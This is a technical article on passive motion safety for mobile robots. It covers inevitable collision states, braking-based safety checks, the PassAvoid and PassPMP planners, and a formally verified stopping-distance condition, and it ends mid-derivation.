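# Passive motion safety: guaranteeing that a robot is stationary whenever a collision occurs

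## Three levels of motion safety for robots among moving people

Passive motion safety, or passive safety for short, is a criterion for how a robot moves among people, vehicles and other moving things. It allows collisions but requires the robot to be at rest when one happens. Roboticists named the criterion in 2009, in work on self-driving cars, and have since applied it to wheeled robots, robot arms and learned controllers.

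Passive motion safety guarantees only that the robot is stationary when a collision occurs, because a controller can't choose how other people move. Even a robot that has stopped in the corner of a room, with no better action left, can be hit by somebody walking backwards with a trolley. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a robot stopped in a corner to show that avoiding collisions usually depends on others being sensible too. A guarantee of zero collisions would therefore also have to cover other people's behaviour.

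Fraichard and Kuffner (2012), in *Guaranteeing Motion Safety for Robots*, sort the causes of collisions into hardware failures, software bugs, errors of perception and errors of reasoning. Passive safety concerns errors of reasoning, meaning bad decisions about where to go. It assumes that the brakes work and that the robot understands its current surroundings correctly.

The phrase also has unrelated uses. In car design, "passive safety" means seat belts, airbags and other equipment that protects people during a crash. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) applies it to factory robots that do not watch for people and instead rely on limited force or on a skin that triggers a stop on contact.

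### Where the robot and everyone else could be

A robot's state is the list of numbers that describes its situation at one instant. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) simulate a car-like robot whose state has five numbers: two coordinates for its position, its heading, its speed and the angle of its front wheels. A control is whatever the robot can command directly, which for this car means its acceleration and the rate at which it turns the front wheels, both within limits. If $s$ is the state and $u$ is the control, an equation of the form $\dot{s} = f(s,u)$ gives the rate at which the state changes. Choosing a control for every moment of some period and integrating the equation from the present state gives a trajectory, the sequence of states that the robot will pass through. A braking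 trajectory brings the robot to a halt. Every trajectory must satisfy the equation with controls that stay within their limits, so a car travelling at 50 miles per hour has no trajectory that stops it on the spot.

The reachable set of a robot or an obstacle is all the places it could occupy by a given time, within the limits on how it moves. ("Obstacle" here means anything the robot could collide with, including people.) A planner has its own robot's limits but very little information about a stranger crossing the room, so the cautious course is to assume only a maximum speed $v_{max}$. After $t$ seconds, a person who is now at point $p$ will be somewhere in a disc of radius $v_{max}t$ around $p$. If time is drawn as a third axis, the growing discs stack into a cone. A person's width adds a constant to the radius.

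In this crude model, the person can reach top speed instantly and reverse direction without slowing, which nobody can do. A limit on acceleration would make the disc grow more slowly at first. The model is still safe because the cone contains every path the person could really take, so a robot that stays outside the cone cannot touch the person.

Places the robot cannot see need the same caution, because somebody may be standing just behind a pillar or just beyond sensor range. Bouraine and colleagues therefore treat every point on the edge of the robot's field of view as a possible obstacle with its own growing disc. As time passes, the area the robot knows to be free shrinks inwards and eventually vanishes.

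The disc around a visible person has the same effect, but it spreads from the inside. Suppose one person stands at the centre of an empty square hall, 20 metres on a side, and has an assumed top speed of 2 metres per second. The corners are 14.1 metres away, so the disc covers the whole floor after 7.1 seconds. Under the model, the person could then be anywhere in the hall, so the planner cannot guarantee that any spot is free. It therefore cannot certify any trajectory in that hall as collision-free beyond 7.1 seconds, which rules out certifying one of infinite duration.

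### Inevitable collision states

Infinite duration is required because a collision can become unavoidable well before the robot touches anything. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms*, gives the example of a vehicle 2 metres from a large wall and heading for it at 100 kilometres per hour. The vehicle has not yet collided, but it will hit the wall in less than a tenth of a second whatever it does.

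Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable Collision States*, gave such situations a general definition. An inevitable collision state is a state from which every possible future motion of the robot ends in a collision. If $\Phi$ is the set of all trajectories open to the robot, and $\varphi(s,t)$ is the state that the trajectory $\varphi$ reaches at time $t$ after starting from $s$, then

$$s \text{ is an inevitable collision state} \iff \forall \varphi \in \Phi,\ \exists t:\ \varphi(s,t) \text{ is a collision state.}$$

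The time $t$ and the obstacle may differ between trajectories. A robot outside these states has at least one collision-free trajectory, and a robot that always keeps such a trajectory available never collides. The concept is still in use. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a function whose sign shows whether a robot in a given state can still avoid collision.

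*Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) uses the example of a robot in a trash compactor, between two plates, one of which advances at constant speed. Suppose the plate will arrive in 10 seconds, the nearest exit is 4 metres away and the robot can move at 2 metres per second. The robot needs 2 seconds to get out, so if it is still waiting after 8 seconds, it enters an inevitable collision state, 2 seconds before the plate arrives. If its planner needs 1 second to reach a decision, it must look at least 3 seconds ahead. These numbers depend on the situation. The planner must look much further ahead if the plate is very broad and slow, and it has almost no time to decide if the plate is close and fast. Fraichard then adds a second moving plate behind the first, slightly offset, and finds states from which the robot could dodge either plate alone but not both, which shows that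 checking obstacles one at a time is unsafe.

Three requirements for any planner follow from this way of thinking, and Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, had already set them out. When a robot decides how to move, it should take into account:

- its own dynamics, such as the distance it needs to stop;
- the future behaviour of the objects around it;
- a sufficient stretch of the future.

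In the 2007 paper, "sufficient" means an infinite time horizon, or at least one long enough to reach a goal where the robot is safe. The 2014 report instead requires an "appropriate" horizon. The compactor example shows that this horizon can be finite but has no fixed upper limit.

Fraichard used the criteria to examine robots already working in public. Rackham, a museum guide in Toulouse, used a method that treats moving visitors as fixed objects. The tour guides Minerva, Rhino and Robox also treated visitors as fixed, but their method allowed for the robot's braking. The automated wheelchair MAid, which its developers tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station, allowed for its own dynamics and for the velocity of the people around it, but ignored any collision that would happen after a set time. Each robot failed at least one criterion, but none had noticeable trouble with collisions.

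Fraichard conjectures that it was the visitors who avoided collisions. The paper offers no measurements to support this, but the conjecture is hard to dismiss because the methods themselves could not explain the good record. If he is right, months of accident-free operation among attentive adults are weak evidence of what the same robot would do among people who cannot see it coming.

### Why absolute safety fails in a crowd

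Absolute motion safety means that no collision ever takes place, whatever happens in the environment. A robot could guarantee this by staying out of inevitable collision states if its planner had a complete and correct model of the future. With people around, only the model with the growing discs is sure to contain the true future. But under that model, every trajectory in the 20-metre hall ends up inside the disc after 7.1 seconds, so every state counts as an inevitable collision state, even that of a robot parked in a corner with nobody near it. The planner therefore cannot use the test to tell good moves from bad ones.

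Some results guarantee that collisions never happen, but only under strong assumptions. Bouraine and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Lumelsky and Tiwari, which requires the robot's top speed to be a multiple of the obstacles' top speed, and a 1996 proof by Kohout and colleagues, which requires obstacles to first appear beyond a distance that depends on their number, size and speed. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) proves that a certain operating range contains no inevitable collision states if the robot has sufficiently more control authority than the obstacle. In that setting the robot can respond to what the obstacle does and keep dodging it, so the growing disc does not rule out a guarantee. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace cannot keep dodging somebody who runs at it.

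Another approach, which Fraichard noted in 2014 that most autonomous vehicles used, is to give each obstacle a probability of being at each place instead of a region where it might be. This suits the uncertainty of real streets, but the planner can then only make a collision unlikely. Fraichard also points out that over long horizons the worst-case region grows to cover everywhere, while the probability spreads out until it is negligible at any given place. Neither model is then much use for deciding where the robot should go.

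### Passive and passive friendly safety

The remaining option is to keep the worst-case model and guarantee less. Maček, Vasquez and colleagues (2009) did this in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, while developing a planner for the SmartTer, a passenger car that a Zurich laboratory had equipped to drive itself. They had in mind the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race in which self-driving cars shared the course with human drivers and at least two competitors collided. They argued that a car perceives only part of its surroundings and can predict only so far ahead, so nobody can guarantee that it will never enter an inevitable collision state. They therefore defined two levels of safety that a car could guarantee with the information it has.

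The lower level, passive safety, allows the car to enter a state only if it could brake to a standstill from there without hitting anything. The car never actively collides with others, though they may still run into it.

Maček and colleagues recognised that passive safety leaves most of the collision avoidance to others. In their example, a passively safe robot may drive onto a railway track because it would have time to stop before a train reached it, even though the train's driver may be unable to stop in time. Passive friendly safety, the higher level, rules this out by requiring that the robot be at rest when a collision takes place and that the other party have had enough time or room to stop or avoid it. Formally, the robot's braking manoeuvre must stay free of collision for longer, so that the other party can brake too.

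A similar case to the railway example occurred in Miami on 15 January 2026. The Straits Times, in *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*, reported that a delivery robot stood motionless on the rails for about 15 minutes before a train crushed it, and that a train at speed may need more than a kilometre to stop. The robot's owner, Coco Robotics, blamed a hardware failure, so the planner did not choose to stop there. The outcome still meets the definition of passive safety, because the robot was at rest when the train hit it.

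Mitsch and colleagues later added a level below these two, static safety, which requires only that the robot never collides with a stationary obstacle. They also stated the assumptions about obstacles that the lower levels require.

| Level | What the robot guarantees | What the planner must know about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits an obstacle that stands still | Where the obstacles are |
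| Passive safety | If a collision takes place, it is at rest | Also an upper limit on their speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It is at rest, and the other party had enough time or room to stop or avoid it | Also how hard they can brake and how quickly they react |
| Absolute safety | No collision ever takes place | Their motion as far ahead as it matters, or limits that let the robot always outmanoeuvre them |

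Each level includes the ones above it in the table. A robot that never collides meets the conditions for passive and passive friendly safety, because both restrict only the collisions that occur. A passively safe robot is also statically safe, because a robot can hit a stationary obstacle only while moving. The knowledge in the right-hand column becomes harder to obtain with each row. A generous limit on walking speed is easy to justify, but reaction time varies from person to person, and someone looking at a phone may not react at all. Passive friendly safety also assumes that the other party wants to avoid the collision.

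### "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing"

Bouraine and colleagues summed up the case for settling on passive safety as "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". The argument behind it is that absolute safety requires the robot to stay clear of the growing discs forever, while passive safety requires this only until the robot has stopped.

In one of their simulations, the robot and the obstacles around it could all move at up to 15 metres per second, the sensors reached 80 metres, and the robot could brake at 7 metres per second squared. The area known to be free disappears within 5.3 seconds, so a search for an endless safe trajectory must fail. But the robot can stop from top speed in 2.1 seconds, so it may still have room to brake even with the same pessimistic discs.

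Fraichard's 2007 paper hints at the same idea. It notes that if nothing else moves, a planner needs to look ahead only as far as the robot's stopping time, because nothing will hit the robot once it has stopped. Passive safety uses that short horizon even when other things move, and accepts that something may hit the robot after it stops.

Planners had used braking in this way for years. Bouraine and colleagues mention work by Hsu and colleagues (2002), Bekris and Kavraki (2007), and Seder and Petrović (2007) that admits only states from which the robot can carry out an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking for a car or circling for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in mid-air. Bouraine and colleagues brought braking into the theory of inevitable collision states by defining a braking inevitable collision state as one from which every way of braking leads to a collision before the robot has stopped.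 Fraichard later reported in the magazine *ERCIM News* that several autonomous vehicles had used passive safety.

Passive safety is a limited guarantee, but Bouraine and colleagues also show that if every moving object in an environment is passively safe, no collisions happen at all. Two objects can collide only if at least one of them is moving, and a moving object that collides has broken its own guarantee. This is a strong result for a fleet of robots under one operator, who can install the same planner in every machine.

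Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, calls motion safety among people an open problem because people are hard to predict, which makes absolute safety impossible to guarantee. Designers can use probabilities to minimise the risk of collision, without a formal guarantee, or they can guarantee something weaker than absolute safety, such as passive safety. Fraichard prefers the guarantee and adds that it seems reasonable to assume that people also try to avoid collisions. That is probably true of most people most of the time, but the proof requires every pedestrian to be certain of stopping before contact, and someone who hurries round a blind corner can't be certain of that.

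The 2015 paper also does not compare how many collisions the two options would lead to. A robot that only minimises risk might be involved in fewer collisions overall than a passively safe one that often halts in busy doorways. Whichever option designers choose, Fraichard asks them to state their robot's level of safety and the conditions under which it holds.

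## Checking that the robot can still stop: braking inevitable collision states

A passively safe robot has to check at every moment whether it can still stop in time. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011), in *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, turned this check into a test a computer can run on any state of the robot. A year later they built the test into a navigation program called PassAvoid and proved that the program is passively safe.

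The test looks for braking inevitable collision states, from which every way of braking leads to a collision before the robot has stopped. Bouraine and colleagues define them formally:

$$s \text{ is a braking inevitable collision state} \iff \forall \tilde u_b \in \tilde U_b^{\,s},\ \exists t \in [0,t_b):\ \tilde s(s,\tilde u_b,t) \text{ is a collision state at time } t.$$

Here $s$ is the robot's present state, and $\tilde u_b$ is a sequence of controls that brings the robot to a halt and keeps it there. The set $\tilde U_b^{\,s}$ contains every such sequence available from $s$. The braking time $t_b$ is how long the chosen sequence takes to stop the robot, and $\tilde s(s,\tilde u_b,t)$ is the robot's state $t$ seconds after it starts to brake. A state that does not meet this definition is passively safe, or p-safe, because at least one braking trajectory from it avoids collision until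 the robot has stopped.

Unlike the definition of an ordinary inevitable collision state, this one considers only braking trajectories, which leaves the robot fewer ways to avoid a collision, but it also ignores everything that happens after the robot stops. A robot halfway across a road may be able to escape a lorry only by accelerating. If the lorry would hit it before it could stop, the robot is in a braking inevitable collision state but not in an ordinary one. A robot between the closing jaws of a compactor is in an ordinary inevitable collision state, because it will be crushed whatever it does, but its state is p-safe as long as it can stop before the jaws touch it.

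The interval $[0,t_b)$ includes the present moment but excludes the moment the robot stops. If the robot is already at rest, $t_b$ is zero and the interval is empty, so no collision can count. Bouraine and colleagues point out that a robot at rest is therefore always p-safe, even while something is in collision with it.

### Making the test computable

A robot can brake in infinitely many ways, so no program can try them all. Bouraine and colleagues prove several properties that reduce the test to a finite amount of work. The first shows how to combine the results for separate obstacles. Let $B_i$ be the region that obstacle $i$ might occupy as time passes, and let $B$ be all $n$ of these regions together. Write $\mathrm{ICS}^b(B_i,\tilde u_b)$ for the set of states from which the braking trajectory $\tilde u_b$ runs into obstacle $i$ before the robot has stopped. Then

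$$\mathrm{ICS}^b(B)=\bigcap_{\tilde u_b}\ \bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathrm{ICS}^b(B_i,\tilde u_b).$$

A state is a braking inevitable collision state only if every braking trajectory leads to a collision before the robot stops (the intersection), and a collision with any one obstacle is enough to rule out a trajectory (the union).

The order of the two operations matters. Suppose a robot can brake while steering left or right, but a cyclist blocks the left and a van blocks the right. Checking the cyclist alone would show that the robot can stop on the right, and checking the van alone would show that it can stop on the left. A program detects that both ways are blocked only if it takes the union first.

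The second property allows the program to test a small selection of braking trajectories. Leaving some out can only enlarge the set of states that it rejects. If the selection omits the robot's one safe way of stopping, the program rejects a p-safe state, which may make the robot slower or more hesitant, but it never accepts a state from which the robot cannot stop. Petti and Fraichard (2005), in *Partial Motion Planning Framework for Reactive Planning within Dynamic Environments*, had tested three braking trajectories for a simulated car, all at full braking, with the wheels turning left, turning right or held as they were. Bouraine and colleagues usually tested nine, at full braking and with different rates of steering. Each added trajectory reduces the number of false alarms but lengthens the calculation.

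The third property limits how far ahead the program must look. A collision counts only if it happens before the robot stops, so the prediction need only extend to the longest braking time in the selection:

$$T_h=\max_{\tilde u_b}\, t_b .$$

One of the simulated robots had a top speed of 20 metres per second and could brake at 7 metres per second squared, so its horizon was at most 2.9 seconds.

The program still has to compute unions and intersections of awkward shapes, which it does using a method from *An Efficient and Generic 2D Inevitable Collision State-Checker* (Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard, 2008). The method fixes the robot's heading, speed and steering angle at their current values and varies only its position. This reduces the five-dimensional problem to a two-dimensional image, where each pixel represents a position at which the robot might start to brake.

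A given braking trajectory displaces the robot by the same amount whichever pixel it starts from. The program therefore finds the starting positions that lead to a collision at time $t$ by taking the region an obstacle could occupy at $t$, widening it by the robot's radius and shifting it back by the robot's displacement at $t$. It repeats this for each time step and draws the shapes on the picture.

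The program uses colours to compute the unions and the intersection. The picture starts out white, and each braking trajectory has a colour that darkens the pixels its shapes cover. If two obstacles block the same trajectory, the second doesn't darken a pixel any further, which gives the union. The colours are chosen so that a pixel turns black only when every trajectory has darkened it, which gives the intersection. If the pixel at the robot's real position is black, the program reports a braking inevitable collision state. The method is fast because graphics cards are built for this kind of drawing.

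### Space the robot cannot see

The prediction must also cover obstacles that the sensors have not detected. Bouraine and colleagues divide the floor into the region the robot can see is empty, the region it cannot see, and the boundary between them. This boundary includes the visible surfaces of obstacles, the limit of the sensors' range, and the lines of sight that pass the edge of a pillar and mark off the hidden area behind it.

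How each part changes over time depends on what the robot knows about it. A fixed obstacle stays where it is, and a moving one follows its forecast if the robot has a reliable one. Every other point, including every point in the unseen region, becomes a growing disc. For their guarantee, Bouraine and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the sensors cannot tell fixed obstacles from moving ones. The robot must then treat even a wall as something that might start moving towards it at full speed.

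This would leave the program with a whole region of growing discs, but their fourth property shows that the discs on the boundary are enough. Suppose somebody hidden at point $p$ could reach a point $q$ in the visible region within $t$ seconds. The straight line from $p$ to $q$ must cross the boundary at a point $b$ that is closer to $q$ than $p$ is, so the disc that grows from $b$ also covers $q$ by time $t$. If the robot drives out of the visible region, it has to cross the boundary, where it meets a disc.

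Researchers still model hidden obstacles in this way. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, enclose each hidden region in a polygon whose sides move outwards at an assumed top speed. Their program, which runs between a robot's controller and its motors, simulates a backup manoeuvre and checks that it stays clear of the growing polygons. It changes the controller's command as little as it can to keep such a manoeuvre available. A robot that reacts only to detected vehicles can arrive at a blind crossing too fast to avoid one that appears from behind a building. The program makes the robot slow down before it reaches the crossing. Kim and colleagues also tested the program on hardware, and each calculation took milliseconds.

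### How PassAvoid chooses a control

The test identifies states a robot should avoid, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot can always avoid them. Most programs that steer around obstacles try a sample of controls and pick one that looks safe. If none does, the program has no control to choose, even though a safe one may exist between those it tried. PassAvoid avoids this problem by always including in its sample the start of a braking trajectory it has already checked.

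It works in short time steps of length $\delta t$ and holds one control constant during each step. The braking trajectories that it tests are therefore made of pieces that each last $\delta t$. At every step, PassAvoid does the following:

1. It tests its selection of braking trajectories from the present state $s_0$. For each one that stays free of collision until the robot has stopped, it puts the first control into a set $K(s_0)$, called the kernel.
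2. It samples other controls from the range that the robot allows.
3. It simulates each sampled control for $\delta t$ and keeps those that cause no collision on the way and end in a p-safe state.
4. It picks one control from the kernel and the surviving samples, and applies it for $\delta t$.

In the third step, PassAvoid checks only the end state of the path for p-safety. This is enough because if a path is collision-free and its last state is p-safe, every state along it is p-safe too, since the robot could follow the path to its end and then brake from there. Petti and Fraichard had proved the corresponding result for ordinary inevitable collision states.

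The guarantee follows by induction. A robot at rest is p-safe, and the control that keeps it at rest is admissible, so PassAvoid can start from there. Suppose the robot is in a p-safe state and has a braking trajectory that PassAvoid has verified. If it applies the first control of that trajectory for $\delta t$, the rest of the trajectory still brings it to a halt without a collision, so the new state is also p-safe. The first control is therefore admissible, and the same argument applies at the next step, so the robot can keep braking if every other control fails.

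This argument assumes that a braking trajectory still passes the test when the robot looks again. The trajectory is actually still safe, because the earlier discs contained every place the obstacles could go. But a new view can show less than the old one. For example, a van might pull up and hide a stretch of pavement that the robot saw was empty a moment ago. A program that relies only on the new view must fill that stretch with possible pedestrians, so it may reject the braking trajectory it accepted before. To keep the guarantee, the robot has to remember the earlier view or be allowed to finish the trajectory it has verified.

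Bouraine and colleagues do not discuss this case in their proof. Kim and colleagues address it explicitly by assuming that a predicted region does not grow unexpectedly between sensor updates and by certifying the robot's state again after each update.

### Why two passively safe robots do not collide

The formal definition also gives a short proof of the result for fleets. A moving robot has a positive braking time, so the interval $[0,t_b)$ includes the present moment. If the robot is in a collision at that moment, every braking trajectory fails immediately and the robot's state is not p-safe. Two robots that always stay in p-safe states therefore cannot collide while either is moving.

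At worst, then, the two robots touch at the instant both stop. The proof extends to any number of robots, because any collision among several robots includes a collision between two. The robots need not communicate or agree on who goes first. Each one must start in a p-safe state, such as at rest, and must assume a top speed for obstacles at least as high as the other robots' real top speed.

Bouraine and colleagues contrast this with earlier schemes for coordinating a group of robots. Those schemes lose their guarantee as soon as something outside the group moves among the robots. If a pedestrian walks among a fleet of passively safe robots, collisions become possible again, but any robot involved in one will be at rest when it happens.

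### The compactor and the blind crowd

Bouraine and colleagues tested PassAvoid in two simulated scenarios, without giving it a destination or any information about where the obstacles would go. The robot could have satisfied the criterion by stopping forever, so they gave priority to controls that kept it moving.

In the first scenario, the robot could move only along a line between a fixed obstacle and another that was closing in on it. Both the robot and the moving obstacle had a top speed of 20 metres per second. The robot first drove towards the moving obstacle, slowed as they got closer, stopped and then reversed. It slowed again as it neared the fixed obstacle behind it, and had come to rest when the moving obstacle hit it 7 seconds after the start. The robot was in an ordinary inevitable collision state throughout, but never in a braking inevitable collision state.

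The second scenario put the robot among 22 moving obstacles, each a disc with a radius of 2.5 metres. The robot and the obstacles all had a top speed of 15 metres per second. Bouraine and colleagues called this a blind crowd because the obstacles did not react to the robot or to one another. PassAvoid tested nine braking trajectories, and over several runs the robot was at rest whenever a collision occurred.

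This is what the proof predicts, so the runs mainly confirm that the program was written correctly. Bouraine and colleagues do not report how many collisions happened or how another program would have performed in the same crowd. The conference version, *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012), calls the simulations a "proof of concept" and treats the proof as the important result.

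They also admit that PassAvoid can steer the robot into collisions it could have avoided. It chooses one control at a time without planning ahead, so the robot may drive into a dead end and stop there when an earlier turn would have taken it out of danger. PassAvoid also moves the robot only between p-safe states, which can rule out an escape, as with the robot that has to accelerate out of a lorry's path.

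The calculation was quick for its time. On an ordinary laptop, checking one state took an average of 49 milliseconds with 4 obstacles, 101 with 10, 123 with 17 and 138 with 22. But PassAvoid needs a check for each sampled control it considers. Ten checks among 22 obstacles would take about 1.4 seconds on that laptop, and a robot at top speed covers 21 metres in that time. A robot with less time can consider fewer samples, since one check of its present state already gives it the kernel. Bouraine and colleagues expected better code and faster hardware to shorten these times.

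### Planning ahead with PassPMP

Bouraine, Fraichard and colleagues (2014), in *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, extended the method to plan ahead towards a goal. Their planner, PassPMP, uses partial motion planning, which Petti and Fraichard had developed for when a robot has no time to plan its whole route. In each cycle, the robot carries out one partial plan while PassPMP computes the next, starting from the state the robot will be in when the cycle ends.

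To find a plan, PassPMP grows a tree of possible motions from that state. It tries several controls at each branching point and keeps a new branch only if the motion is free of collision and ends in a p-safe state. If no control passes, it adds a braking trajectory instead. One must exist, because the branching point was itself p-safe. When time runs out, PassPMP chooses the partial plan with the lowest cost,

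$$f = w_d\,\lVert s_{\text{end}}-s_{\text{goal}}\rVert + w_t\,\Delta T,$$

where the first term measures how far from the goal the plan ends, $\Delta T$ is the time it takes, and the weights $w_d$ and $w_t$ set the balance between them. The cost affects only the choice among plans that have already passed the safety checks.

A robot that plans and moves at the same time always acts on slightly old information. PassPMP predicts the obstacles' motion from what the robot sees at the start of one cycle, and the robot carries out the resulting plan during the next cycle. Bouraine and colleagues therefore require a cycle to be shorter than half the horizon $T_h$, so that the prediction covers both cycles. This condition looks too weak, because the robot must also be able to brake from the end of the plan. The prediction would have to cover two cycles plus the braking time, whereas $T_h$ is only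 the longest braking time. With growing discs, the planner can extend the prediction as far as it needs, but the discs then leave less free space to plan in.

In a simulation with 22 moving obstacles, PassPMP brought a car-like robot to its goal. The robot accelerated to its top speed and then slowed to 14 metres per second, although it could have carried on without any risk of collision. Later it sped up again and then slowed to about 3 metres per second. It slowed both times because the planner had to allow for an obstacle that might come out of unseen space, until a new view showed that the space was empty.

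Bouraine and colleagues report that PassPMP works better than PassAvoid, but they give no measurements of the difference. *Safe Motion Planning Based on a New Encoding Technique for Tree Expansion* (2020) describes a successor that searches the tree using particle swarm optimisation. Its developers compared it with PassPMP and tested it on a real robot.

### What the growing discs cost in a crowd

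The slowdowns become much worse among pedestrians. In *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, Liu, Roehm and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second that had to cross an area full of pedestrians. They compared two versions of the robot's software that differed only in the safety check. One used the growing discs from the work on braking inevitable collision states. The other used the pedestrians' current velocities and assumed that nobody could accelerate at more than 0.6 metres per second squared. Both required the robot to be able to stop before it could touch anybody.

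| 60 pedestrians, average speed of the robot | Growing discs | Velocity and limited acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Moving with the crowd | 0.25 m/s | 0.92 m/s |
| Crossing the crowd | 0.21 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| Moving against the crowd | 0.05 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

The robot with the growing discs needed almost nine minutes to cover 23 metres against the crowd. It never hit anyone while moving, but neither did the robot with the narrower prediction. The simulated pedestrians also tried to avoid the robot, so a crowd that ignored it could have slowed it further.

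The narrower prediction is faster because it relies on stronger assumptions about people. Liu and colleagues compared it with recordings of 420 pedestrians in a Zurich street, and it contained the real movement in 98.8 per cent of about 20,000 test cases. Most of the failures involved people who moved faster than the assumed limit of 2 metres per second. With the same limit, the growing discs would fail in those cases too, but they would still cover somebody who turned or sped up abruptly. The narrower prediction also requires each person's current velocity, which a robot cannot measure for somebody out of sight. Liu and colleagues conclude that the more cautious model is still necessary for people who may step out from behind a corner.

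## How much distance a stop in time requires

PassAvoid simulates braking trajectories to check whether the robot can still stop in time. A robot that uses only its distance from the nearest obstacle can check this with a formula instead. Mitsch and colleagues derived how far from the obstacle a robot must be before it may accelerate or turn onto a new curve. They then used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that a robot that follows this rule is passively safe.

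The formula uses five quantities:

- $v$, the robot's present speed;
- $A$, its greatest acceleration;
- $b$, the braking it can always achieve;
- $V$, the top speed of any obstacle;
- $\varepsilon$, the longest time between two of the robot's decisions.

The obstacles behave as they do in the model with the growing discs, with $V$ as their only limit.

### Adding up the distance

The worst case is an obstacle straight in front of the robot, moving toward it at top speed $V$. If the robot is moving at speed $v$ and immediately brakes with deceleration $b$, it stops after $v/b$ seconds. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/(2b)$. Meanwhile, the obstacle travels $V\,v/b$ toward it.

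The robot may be unable to brake immediately, because it makes only one decision per control cycle. If it has just started to accelerate, up to $\varepsilon$ seconds may pass before the next decision. In that time it covers $\varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2$, and its speed rises to $v + A\varepsilon$. The higher speed lengthens the braking distance by

$$\frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2-v^2}{2b}=\frac{A}{b}\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon v\right).$$

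The delay therefore costs the robot $\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon v\right)$ in all. It also gives the obstacle more time to approach: $\varepsilon$ seconds for the cycle and $A\varepsilon/b$ seconds for the extra braking. The obstacle can travel $\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\varepsilon V$ in that time. If $D$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, the condition for passive safety is the sum of all these parts:

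$$D>\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{Vv}{b}+\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon(v+V)\right).$$

Setting $V$ to zero gives the condition for static safety, where obstacles stand still:

$$D>\frac{v^2}{2b}+\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon v\right).$$

Passive friendly safety needs a longer distance than either.

Mitsch and colleagues measure $D$ as the larger of the separations along the $x$ and $y$ axes to simplify the arithmetic in the proof. This number is never greater than the ordinary distance, so the condition stays safe. But the robot keeps a square clear around itself instead of a circle, and towards the corners of the square it keeps up to 41 per cent more distance than it needs.

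### A robot at walking pace

Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second, can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared, and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. People around it walk at up to 1 metre per second. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for one more cycle, covering 0.05 metres and reaching 1.05 metres per second. It then needs 0.55 metres to stop, so static safety requires 0.60 metres in total.

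The whole manoeuvre takes 1.1 seconds, and a person can walk 1.1 metres in that time, so passive safety requires 1.70 metres. Almost two thirds of that distance allows for the person's movement. If people could move at 2 metres per second, the robot would need 2.80 metres. (A table in the 2016 preprint lists 0.61 metres for passive safety, but it repeats the figures for static safety.)

The formula can also be solved for the speed. Mitsch and colleagues do this for a corridor, where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, and for a doorway, where it is 0.25 metres away.

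| Distance to the nearest obstacle | Maximum speed, static safety | Maximum speed, passive safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m (corridor) | 1.48 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.25 m (doorway) | 0.61 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

These are the highest speeds at which the robot may still accelerate. If it could brake twice as hard, its limit in the corridor would rise from 0.77 to 1.30 metres per second.

The doorway limit of 0.12 metres per second is very slow, but it applies only if the robot treats the door frame as something that might start moving. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a version in which each obstacle has its own top speed. If the frame's top speed is set to zero, the robot may pass at 0.61 metres per second as long as nobody is near. This requires sensors that can reliably tell a door frame from a person.

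Passive motion safety can prevent a robot from moving at all. Suppose a robot accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and works among people who move at up to 2 metres per second. If it accelerates from rest for one cycle, it needs 0.2 seconds to start and stop again, and a person can cover 0.4 metres in that time. The robot itself moves 0.02 metres, so it needs 0.42 metres of clearance before it is allowed to start. It therefore cannot pass through a doorway where something 0.25 metres away might move.

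### What the proof covers

The calculation above considers one straight-line encounter. To cover every encounter, Mitsch and colleagues describe the robot and the obstacle in differential dynamic logic, a language that combines a program's decisions with differential equations for physical motion. Their model repeats three steps any number of times:

1. The obstacle picks any velocity up to $V$.
2. The robot brakes fully, stays where it is if it is already at rest, or accelerates along a new curve. It may accelerate only if the distance condition holds.
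3. Both move for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds.

The theorem is that if the robot starts at rest, then after every possible run of this model, $D$ is positive whenever $v$ is not zero. The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break:

$$v\neq 0\ \rightarrow\ D>\frac{v^2}{2b}+V\frac{v}{b}.$$

Under the invariant, a moving robot always has enough distance to stop if it brakes now. The invariant has no term for the delay, so at 1 metre per second the example robot must always have 1.50 metres, but it needs 1.70 metres before it may accelerate.

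The invariant holds at the start because the robot is at rest. Suppose it holds at some later moment and the robot brakes for $t$ seconds. The robot and the obstacle can reduce the distance by at most $vt-\frac{b}{2}t^2+Vt$. The robot's speed is now $v-bt$, so the distance it needs is

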